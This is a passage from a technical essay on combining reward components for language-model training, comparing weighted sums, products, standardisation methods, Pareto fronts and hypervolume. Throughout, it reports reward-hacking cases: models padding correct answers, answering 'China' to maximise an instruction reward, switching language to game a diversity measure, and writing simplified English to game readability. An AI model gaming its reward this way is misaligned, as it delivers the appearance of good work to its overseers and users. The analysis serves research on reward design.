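Compensation and measurement gaps are both ways for a score to differ from what its designers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true worth of output $y$ to request $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score used in training. (They are not the group behind CreativeBench.) They call the difference the proxy gap:

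$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

A gap between the score and an output's true quality does harm when it makes the score rank two outputs in the wrong order. The survey calls this misspecification. If the score is two points too low for every output, the ranking stays the same and training goes as it should.

For reward hacking itself, the survey cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the score lowers the expected true reward. If optimisation changes a generator from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, this means

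$$E_{\pi'}[\tilde r] > E_{\pi}[\tilde r] \quad \text{and} \quad E_{\pi'}[r^*] < E_{\pi}[r^*]$$

For exploitation to occur, the score must be wrong about some outputs, the generator must be able to produce them, and the optimisation must be strong enough to make them common. The survey attributes these errors to compression. A score reduces everything people care about to a number, so outputs of very different worth can get the same number.

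Such ties explain a good deal about the exploits above. In each case, the tie caused harm because something else in the scoring favoured the worse output. Clean and padded solutions both passed the check on the final answer, but the padded ones earned a larger diversity bonus. Under IFTrain's reward, "China" got the same mark that a full chapter would have earned, and a single word was less likely to break a rule. An extra carbon counted the same as a new structure in GuacaMol's novelty score, and it scored better on the two measures of resemblance.

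The survey adds a third force, in which the generator and the evaluator adapt to each other during training. None of these cases required it, since the models exploited weaknesses in fixed programs that checked final answers and IFTrain's requirements.

Under the strict definition, not all of the cases are reward hacking. IFTrain comes closest, because the reward rose to its maximum while the model's score on AdvancedIF, a separate test of instruction-following, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%. The fall is small, but responses like "China" leave little doubt that instruction-following got worse. AddCarbon involved no optimisation, so it shows only that the benchmark was misspecified. Whether DQO's padded answers qualify depends on how much a reader minds an extra problem after a correct solution. Llama's loss of line structure under CoVO training doesn't clearly qualify either, because the CoVO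 score barely rose.

Compensation is the hardest to classify, because whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers would accept. In the DQO run where quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44, the model's outputs became much more varied. Someone who wanted raw material for a brainstorm might be happy with that trade-off, but it would be reward hacking for someone who wanted ten usable answers.

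## Does it help to change the weights, or to multiply instead of adding?

If a combined score lets originality make up for too much poor constraint adherence, its designers can give originality less weight or multiply the components instead of adding them. Both changes can help, but a weighted sum may miss a good compromise whatever the weights are, and a product prevents compensation only if outputs that break the constraints score close to zero on adherence.

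Take four answers to the same request, with invented scores from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Originality | Adherence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary, meets every requirement | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| B: fairly original, meets most requirements | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C: very original, meets few requirements | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| D: as original as possible, meets none | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

If originality has weight $w$ and adherence has weight $1 - w$, the weighted sums are $1 - 0.8w$ for A, $0.6 - 0.1w$ for B, $0.3 + 0.6w$ for C and $w$ for D. A scores highest when $w$ is below 0.5, C when $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and D when $w$ is above 0.75. B never scores highest, but it comes closest at $w = 0.5$, where it scores 0.55 and both A and C score 0.6.

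A designer who gradually raises the weight of originality will therefore see adherence drop from 1.0 to 0.3 in one step, and may conclude that there are no options in between. Multiplying the originality and adherence scores instead of adding them selects B.

### Why no weight selects B

If we plot originality on the horizontal axis and adherence on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. The answer with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as we slide it up and to the right. B is below the line through A and C, because that line has an adherence of 0.7 at B's originality and B's adherence is only 0.6. The sliding line therefore always leaves B before it has left both A and C.

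B is still on the Pareto front, because no other answer is at least as good on both components. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points unsupported, meaning they are on the front but no weighted sum selects them. If B's adherence were 0.75, it would win for weights between about 0.45 and 0.53.

Rejecting B makes some sense, because a generator that gave A four times out of seven and C the other three would average 0.5 for originality and 0.7 for adherence, which beats giving B every time. But a user who gets only one answer may well prefer B to a random choice between A and C.

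When the whole front curves inwards like this, a weighted sum can select only its two ends. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 different weights on an invented front of this shape, and the weighted sum chose only the two extreme designs. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes weighted sums as risky when the shape of the front isn't known beforehand, which is usually the case with a language model.

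The effect of a weight also depends on the units. Suppose we measure originality from 0 to 10, leave adherence as it is, and add the two with equal weight. The totals are 3.0 for A, 5.6 for B, 9.3 for C and 10.0 for D, so D wins despite meeting no requirements. On the old scale, this is the same as giving originality a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. We therefore learn little from "equal weights" unless we also know how widely each component ranges. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ranking by product, because every product becomes ten times larger.

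### When does multiplying help?

Points with the same product lie on a curve instead of a straight line. To match B's product of 0.30, an answer with A's originality would need an adherence of 1.5, which is impossible, and one with C's originality would need 0.33.

Designers can still favour one component by using exponents as weights:

$$o^{\alpha} \times a^{1-\alpha}$$

where $o$ is originality and $a$ is adherence. This is a weighted geometric mean. With these four answers, A wins when $\alpha$ is below 0.36, B wins from 0.36 to 0.54, and C wins above that. D can win only at $\alpha = 1$, when adherence no longer counts. An exponent isn't a sure remedy in training, though: Albalak and colleagues raised the exponent on quality from 1 to 2 in DGRPO's product reward, and the trade-off remained.

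Padmakumar and colleagues combine originality and quality with a harmonic mean, which for our two components is

$$\frac{2oa}{o + a}$$

The harmonic mean also picks B, at 0.55, and gives D zero. But its ranking, unlike a product's, depends on the units. If originality runs from 0 to 10, A wins with 1.33 against 1.07 for B. This happens because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, which is now nearly always adherence. The change of scale therefore makes the harmonic mean favour adherence, even though it makes a plain sum favour originality.

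All these methods still let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. In a product, doubling originality offsets halving adherence, so the result depends on how low a failure scores. The seven unrhymed lines about the cat scored 10 for originality and 5 for value, while the better limerick scored 2 and 7. Adding the scores put the unrhymed lines ahead by 15 to 9, and multiplying them widens the lead to 50 to 14. For the limerick to win under multiplication, the unrhymed lines would have to score below 1.4 for value.

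In GRPO, multiplying the scores has an even worse effect on that group of four. The better limerick's advantage falls from +0.2 under addition to −0.2, so training makes it less likely, and the advantage of the unrhymed lines rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

Multiplying also requires components that can't be negative, but a reward model's raw scores often can be. If two poor answers both have a quality of −2 and their diversity scores are 1 and 0.2, their products are −2 and −0.4, so the more diverse answer ranks lower.

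Originality needs an upper limit too. Since $\log(o \times a) = \log o + \log a$, adding logarithms ranks outputs the same way as multiplying. The unscaled, equally weighted version of Franceschelli and Musolesi's score therefore ranks poems by the probability of guessing the request from the poem, multiplied by the poem's rarity. Rarity has no limit, so if a change makes the request a thousand times less likely to be guessed but the poem ten thousand times rarer, the product rises tenfold.

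Even a limit of 1 may not be enough if ordinary outputs score near zero. An increase in originality from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the total by a hundred, enough to outweigh a drop in adherence from 1 to just over 0.01.

Drug design offers a good test of multiplying, because a molecule there usually has to meet every requirement. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, gave a language model a starting molecule and asked it to improve the properties that fell short while preserving the others and the core structure. They compared several ways of combining the scores for each property:

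| Training | Success rate | Similarity to starting molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and rescaled properties | 48.9% | 0.59 |

A molecule counts as a success if it improves the target properties and keeps the others stable. Training with the arithmetic mean made the model worse at producing such molecules. The researchers think the model improved the easy properties and sacrificed the rest.

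The rescaling in the last row does what a product needs. For a property that has to improve, with value $v$ and target $T$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(v - T)}}$$

where $k$ sets how steep the curve is. A molecule exactly on target scores 0.5. If the target is one unit above the starting value and $k$ is 5, a molecule that hasn't improved at all scores 0.007, and one that overshoots the target by a unit scores 0.993. Failure now scores close to zero, and a big overshoot on one property earns almost nothing extra. A second formula handles the properties that have to stay as they are, with scores that fall off on both sides of an acceptable range.

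These results favour multiplying partly because a molecule counted as a success only if it met every requirement at once. None of the components measured originality, so the experiment is better evidence about how to satisfy several requirements together than about how a model would trade them for unusual molecules.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, the method that scores an answer by the proportion of other answers with a different meaning. The reward is

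$$r = \text{quality} \times \text{diversity}$$

with diversity between 0 and 1. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a reward model scored their quality.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
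| Llama 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests, here with an adjustment for length. EQ-Bench uses another model to rate creative writing, and NoveltyBench counts distinct answers. DARLING did better than quality-only training on all three measures for both trained models. The smaller model was only slightly more diverse than before training, so DARLING mostly prevented the loss of diversity that quality-only training causes.

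Multiplication accounts for less of this than the table suggests. DARLING also leaves out the last step of GRPO's advantage, the division by the group's standard deviation, whereas the quality-only training in the table keeps it. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the smaller model:

| Reward | Divided by standard deviation? | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
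|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division raised the quality-only model's AlpacaEval win rate by 3.8 points, more than half of DARLING's 6.4-point lead. It also closed nearly all of the gap in creative writing. But it did little to increase diversity without the diversity reward.

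Li and colleagues explain that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when a reward model gives every answer a similar score. They found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

They also compared the product with a sum, after standardising quality and diversity so that neither had the larger range:

| Test | Quality only | Standardised sum | Product |
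|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 57.0% | 60.8% | 65.3% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 61.1% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 33.9% | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| Distinct answers | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 |

The product did better than the sum on AlpacaEval. The two were about equal elsewhere, with the Arena-Hard differences within the margin of error. Li and colleagues preferred the product mainly because it doesn't require choosing weights or matching scales. That is a fair practical reason, but a sum with sensible scales clearly got most of the benefit.

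In mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct answer's reward equals its diversity and a wrong answer's reward is 0 however unusual it is. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses another method, and one is wrong. The reward is 2/7 for each of the six, 1 for the unusual correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, with a mean of 0.34. Without the division, the advantages are −0.05 for each of the six, +0.66 for the unusual correct answer and −0.34 for the wrong one, so training makes the common correct method slightly less likely.

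Accuracy rose, although we might expect rewarding diversity to lower it. On four sets of competition problems, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING was correct on 26.9% of single attempts, compared with 23.4% when trained on correctness alone. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. A larger model also improved on both measures. Li and colleagues think the diversity reward makes the model explore more during training and so discover better solutions.

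The gain depended on how the researchers measured diversity. In another version, they compared wording instead of meaning, using the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. On ordinary requests, it scored about as well as DARLING for quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, accuracy on single attempts fell to 22.5%, slightly lower than with training on correctness alone. The model often gamed the measure by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

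Multiplication couldn't prevent this, just as it couldn't stop DQO's model from adding a problem about Bobby's dog after a correct answer.

### The component that varies most can take over

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, giving adherence more weight changes nothing when every answer has the same adherence.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each component influences the advantage. For a very large group and components that are unrelated to one another, the correlation between component $i$ and the advantage is

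$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of $\sqrt{1 + 25}$, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first component.

They saw the result when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One component of the reward measured accuracy, and the other measured readability by checking for difficult Japanese words. The model learned to avoid Japanese altogether. It turned a passage about how technology had changed people's lives into simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

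Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by standardising each component separately before adding them. The judge then preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time, although its average readability was barely higher than before training.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea, with a further standardisation across the whole training batch to stop the advantages from growing as designers add components. Leaving out that last step, the advantage of an answer is

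$$A = \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_k$ is its score on component $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that component.

The four answers from the start of the section show what changes. Measure originality from 0 to 10 again, keep adherence from 0 to 1, and give both a weight of 1:

| Answer | GRPO advantage | Originality, standardised | Adherence, standardised | GDPO advantage |
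|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.40 | −1.41 | +1.42 | +0.01 |
| B | −0.48 | −0.47 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| C | +0.82 | +0.78 | −0.47 | +0.31 |
| D | +1.07 | +1.09 | −1.28 | −0.19 |

GRPO's advantages are almost the same as the standardised originality scores, so training reinforces D most. GDPO makes D less likely, and its advantages would be the same whether originality ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.

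Within a group, though, GDPO is still a weighted sum. The standard deviations set the weights, which here give originality a weight of about 0.54 on the original scale. C therefore wins, and no choice of $w_k$ would make B win.

Liu and colleagues give another argument for their method, GDPO. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored on two tests. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer passes both, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because it divides by the larger spread. GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and +1.41, so the better answer has more effect on the model.

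In their experiments, they trained models to solve mathematics problems within a limit of 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
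| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO was better than GRPO on both measures, and the smaller model lost hardly any accuracy while meeting a limit it had nearly always broken. On easier problem sets, the larger model's accuracy was about the same with either method. In a separate task that required small Qwen models to call software tools in a fixed format, GDPO improved both accuracy and format. The smallest model gained 2.6 points in accuracy and 4.3 in format, averaged over five runs.

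They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the change that had helped in DARLING. On the tool-calling task, the resulting model got the format right 0% of the time. Dropping the division seems to help with one noisy reward, but when several rewards are combined, it leaves them on different scales. Here the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward from 0 to 1.

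Results are similar for models that work with images. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe pictures, rewarding it for accuracy, completeness and good writing. Standardising each reward separately raised the model's score for correct and complete descriptions from 43.3 to 52.0, while GRPO on the plain sum lowered it to 38.0. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator, and both faithfulness to the request and a measure of human preference improved.

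### When separate standardisation backfires

Standardising gives every component the same spread, including components whose differences don't matter. Suppose a model writes 16 poems and only one fails to meet the form. That poem gets a standardised score of −3.87 for adherence. If it scores 0.51 for originality and the rest all score 0.50, its standardised originality score is +3.87, so a lead of 0.01 in originality cancels out complete failure on form.

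*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this weakness for yes-or-no scores, ties and outliers, where most of the advantage can end up on a single answer. It proposes a different rescaling that compresses extreme gaps. Franceschelli's earlier versions of CoVO, which also standardised value and originality separately, may have had a similar problem when they put web addresses into poems.

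In the molecule experiments, separate standardisation with a plain average did worst of all. The success rate was 9.5%, compared with 24.2% for GRPO with an arithmetic mean. Gao and colleagues raised it to 37.3% by replacing the average with a formula that depends mostly on the weakest property:

$$A = -\log \sum_k e^{-A_k}$$

where $A_k$ is the standardised score for property $k$. With the same rescaling of properties as before, success reached 47.0%, close to the 48.9% of the geometric mean. The way of combining the properties apparently mattered more than whether the researchers standardised them separately. Applied to our four answers, the formula still puts C first, but B moves up from third place to second.

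*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, records four failed attempts with variants of GDPO. It attributes the failures to several minor rewards diluting the emphasis on correctness, and advises giving those rewards only to correct answers. One of the four runs also ran out of memory, which makes the evidence slightly less clear.

### Can lower weights restore the balance?

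Liu and colleagues tested changing the reward weights in their mathematics experiments. Both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so they lowered the weight of the length reward for the larger model.

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. A designer who tried only 0.75 and 0.5 could easily have concluded that weights make no difference. This fits the four answers, where the result stays the same over a wide range of weights and then changes suddenly, although the researchers attribute the pattern here to the difference in difficulty.

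The weights worked more predictably once an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With that rule and GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. For creative writing, *RLMR* (2025) also reports that its method gave better results than training with fixed weights.

### Weighting the lessons instead of the answers

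Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, use weights in a different place. Their method starts from pairs of answers that people wrote to the same prompt, where human raters found one more creative than the other. Direct Preference Optimization then makes the preferred answer more likely. The researchers multiply each pair's training loss, which drives the change in the model, by

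$$\lambda_d d + \lambda_n n + \lambda_s s + \lambda_q q$$

where $d$, $n$, $s$ and $q$ are the preferred answer's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the $\lambda$s are the weights. If one pair's total is 0.9 and another's is 0.3, the loss from the first counts three times as much.

High surprise can compensate for low quality in this sum, but the consequences are milder than in GRPO because the scores only affect how much each pair counts. Human ratings determine which answer the model is trained to favour, so surprising gibberish is favoured only if raters preferred it.

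The measures are still imperfect. Diversity is an answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt, surprise depends on the answer's probability under another language model, and quality comes from a reward model. Novelty is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning an answer's words are and the usual figure for that prompt, so an answer whose words are unusually similar in meaning also counts as novel.

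Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on about 42,000 pairs from tests of human creativity. On new prompts, the model rewarded for novelty, diversity or surprise alone generally scored highest on that measure. Rewarding quality as well raised the quality score but lowered the score on the original target. Rewarding all four together also produced less novelty, diversity and surprise than rewarding those three without quality. Changing the weights therefore shifted the balance, though the researchers describe the drop in quality from creativity training as small.

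They then varied the weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For most of the measures, 0.5 gave the largest gain, and higher weights added little or made the results slightly worse. We may not learn much about the trade-off from this experiment, because the balance between two measures changes only when the ratio of their weights does. If only one weight was above zero in each run, raising it from 0.5 to 2 would multiply every pair's loss by four and leave the pairs' relative importance unchanged.

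People also compared the models' sentence completions with those of four other models, including GPT-4o. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four on overall creativity, and the version also trained for quality did slightly less well. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance, because the study made only 320 comparisons across 20 pairs of models, or about 16 per pair.

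Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt hadn't asked for them. The quality score may also have missed this problem. None of the four weights applied to a separate measure of safety, so changing them offered no direct way to correct it.

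## What does a Pareto comparison show that a single score hides?

A Pareto comparison scores originality and adherence separately. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The comparison rejects only dominated answers, and the rest make up the Pareto front. Keeping the scores separate shows when two answers with similar totals are very different compromises, a difference that a single score hides. The comparison doesn't determine which compromise is best, and the front can include answers that nobody would want.

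Answers A to D, from the comparison of sums and products, are all on the front. A fifth answer, E, is not:

| Answer | Originality | Adherence | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | No, B dominates it |

An answer that meets none of the requirements can still be on the Pareto front if it is the most original in the set. Only an equally original answer that meets some of the requirements would remove it. A generator can therefore reach the front by writing gibberish that scores highest on originality.

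An answer on the Pareto front is not necessarily better than one off it. Most users would prefer E to D, and the product of the two scores is also higher for E (0.20) than for D (0). E is off the front only because B is available.

The Pareto front excludes fewer answers as the number of components grows. If 100 answers had random scores that were unrelated across components, about 5 would be on the front with two components and about 14 with three.

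### Comparing sets by hypervolume

Comparing two generators means comparing sets of answers. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) surveys the most common measure for this, hypervolume. The hypervolume of a set is the size of the region its members dominate, down to a chosen reference point. With two components, it is an area.

If the reference point is zero on both components, each answer covers a rectangle as wide as its originality and as high as its adherence. Where rectangles overlap, the area counts once. For A to D, from left to right, this gives

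$$0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.50$$

Without B, the total hypervolume is 0.41, so B contributes 0.09, even though no choice of weights would give it the highest weighted sum. For a single answer, the hypervolume measured from zero is the product of its scores.

The result depends on the reference point. The table shows how much the total would fall if we removed each answer:

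| Reference point (originality, adherence) | Total | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 3.50 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |

With the distant reference point, A contributes most, and D contributes more than B. With the close one, A and D contribute nothing. *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on comparing such sets, also describes how a distant reference point gives more weight to the edges of the front, while a close one excludes everything outside the region it marks off.

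*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the reference point a tenth of the range below the worst score on each component. Here the reference point would be 0.12 for originality and −0.1 for adherence, so D would receive a contribution of 0.01 for an answer that does nothing the user asked.

Changing the scale of a component can change which set has the larger hypervolume, depending on the kind of change. Guerreiro and colleagues state that rescaling doesn't change the order of sets, while *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) warns that hypervolume is extremely sensitive to poor scaling, and both can be right. If we measure originality from 0 to 10 and move the reference point to match, every hypervolume becomes ten times larger and the order stays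 the same. If we instead square the originality scores, the same answers still dominate the same others, but B alone falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while C alone falls only from 0.27 to 0.24 and overtakes it. Originality has no natural unit, so someone has to choose between such scales.

### Where language models fall on a front

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) starts with the Divergent Association Task, a popular test that measures only one component of creativity. The test asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible and scores how far apart they are in meaning. None of the 15 language models in the study scored higher than a program that picked random nouns from a dictionary database.

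They therefore designed a conditional version, CDAT, in which the nouns must also relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. The test uses the first seven valid nouns and calculates two scores from their embeddings:

- Novelty is 100 times one minus the cosine between two of the nouns, averaged over all 21 pairs. This measures how far the nouns lie from one another, so it is closer to diversity than to originality.
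- Appropriateness is 100 times one plus the cosine between a noun and the cue, averaged over the seven nouns.

These two scores conflict partly for geometric reasons. Nouns that all lie close to the cue can't be very far from one another. Let $c$ be the average cosine between the nouns and the cue. If we scale each noun's vector to length 1, the sum of the seven vectors extends at least $7c$ in the cue's direction, so its squared length is at least $49c^2$. That squared length also equals 7 plus 42 times the average cosine between pairs. Putting the two together gives

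$$\text{novelty} \le \frac{700}{6}\,(1 - c^2)$$

The highest possible novelty is about 106 when $c$ is 0.3, 88 when it is 0.5, and 60 when it is 0.7, so some trade-off is built into the test. The bound doesn't show how close any model comes to it, and a model may still have room to improve on both scores.

CDAT's main score measures only novelty, but a model receives a score only if its answers are more appropriate than random nouns. For each model, the researchers compared the appropriateness of its lists for 539 cues with that of 500 random lists. The model's average had to be significantly higher at the 0.001 level, and every model passed at every temperature.

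With so many lists, a model could pass this test with an average only about 0.2 standard deviations above random. The real models exceeded that threshold by at least two standard deviations. But because the test applies to a model's average, a model that usually stayed on topic could still raise its novelty by answering some cues with random nouns.

Smaller, faster models generally had higher novelty, and larger models had higher appropriateness. Both kinds were on the Pareto front, and no model led on both scores. Plotting both scores suggests that the small models stray further from the cue than the large ones, whereas the main score alone makes the small models look more creative.

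Another summary of the same plot gives mixed results, with a small advantage for the larger models. Nakajima and colleagues drew a line between the random nouns and a set of very common associations, then measured how far each model on the front lay above or below it. The choice of summary therefore affects which models appear more creative.

The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely shifts their output towards appropriateness and away from novelty. Consistent with this, raising the temperature did little for the novelty of several heavily trained models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fall elsewhere on the trade-off.

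The novelty ranking also depends on the embedding model. Three of the four embedding models tested ranked the language models by novelty in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. The fourth, BERT, produced a ranking that did not correlate significantly with the others. The researchers think this is because BERT's vectors cluster in a few directions, which distorts the cosines between them.

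### Did CreativityNeuro reach a better front?

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues strengthened some of the internal weights of six models, whose answers were then rated more original but less useful. The change may have moved the models along their existing trade-off between originality and usefulness, or given them a better or worse one.

The method needs no training and no examples of creative answers. Each weight in a model multiplies an incoming signal, and the researchers scored its importance for the creative prompts and for the plain ones as

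$$S_{ij} = \sum |W_{ij}| \times \lVert x_j \rVert$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight, $\lVert x_j \rVert$ is the size of the signal it receives, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the prompts. They took the top 1% to 20% for the creative prompts, removed the overlap with the plain ones, and multiplied the rest by $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a weight of −0.50 becomes −0.55.

When the unaltered models suggested uses for everyday objects, the correlation with rated utility was −0.49 for originality and −0.64 for surprise. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the loss of utility was an expected result of making the answers more original. That is plausible, but the correlation among ordinary answers predicts only a certain amount of loss. If originality and utility ratings vary equally, −0.49 implies that raising originality by 0.36 standard deviations, the average gain,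 would lower utility by about 0.18 standard deviations. A larger drop would suggest that altering the weights also reduced utility in some other way.

The altered models' accuracy also fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tried to protect this knowledge by leaving out weights that were important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points.

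To check whether the altered models had a better Pareto front, the researchers calculated hypervolume from the ratings for originality, surprise and utility. It was 15.2% larger than for the unaltered models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .18). If the alteration had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 18% of the time.

Even a significant result wouldn't have settled the question. A set that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume, but the converse is not always true. Suppose one generator produces A and B, and a second produces B and C. Their hypervolumes, measured from zero, are 0.38 and 0.42, so the second's is about 11% larger. But the second generator doesn't produce A, the only answer that meets every requirement, so it is worse for a user who needs all of them met.

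Counting surprise separately from originality makes this more likely. If surprise always equalled originality in the same example, the volumes would be 0.166 and 0.318, and the second generator's lead would grow from 11% to 92%. Real ratings of surprise and originality probably overlap a good deal, though they aren't identical, so a method that raises both gets credit twice for much the same change.

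A more direct test would compare altered and unaltered answers with the same originality rating. If the altered answers were reliably more useful at every originality rating, the Pareto front would have improved.

### Keeping the best answer of each kind

A search can keep many good answers and let someone choose later, instead of settling on one compromise. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced a simple way to do this, MAP-Elites. A user picks a measure of performance and a few features that should vary, such as the height and weight of a robot. The program divides the features into a grid and looks for the best solution in each cell. It might return the fastest tall, heavy robot and the fastest short, light one, even if the tall one is slower.

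This differs from keeping a Pareto front. Suppose adherence is the performance measure and the grid divides originality into four equal bands. A, E and B each have their own band. C and D share the top band, so the program keeps only C, which has better adherence. The grid therefore keeps E, which is not on the Pareto front, and discards D, which is. With narrower bands, D would have its own band and be kept.

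Keeping a variety of solutions can also help a program find the best one. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, and MAP-Elites found better networks than a search that selected for performance alone. The lineages they traced for some of the best networks often passed through distant parts of the grid. They described these results as preliminary.

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, adapted MAP-Elites to writing by having language models produce and judge the texts. Quality-diversity is the general name for searches that look for good solutions of many different kinds. Their poetry grid has 25 cells, for the same five forms and five tones that Franceschelli and Musolesi used. The search works as follows:

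1. Start the grid with a seed poem.
2. Pick a poem from the grid at random.
3. Ask GPT-4 to write a new poem inspired by it, in a different form and tone.
4. Ask GPT-4 which form and tone the new poem is closest to, and how good it is from 1 to 10.
5. Put the poem in the matching cell if the cell is empty or if the poem has a higher rating than the one already there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2, for 200 rounds in all.

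The user makes the final choice by picking a poem from the finished grid, but the designers have already made some choices by deciding what the rows and columns would be. In another experiment, on stories about a spy and a politician, the grid varied which of the two was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a writer would naturally care about.

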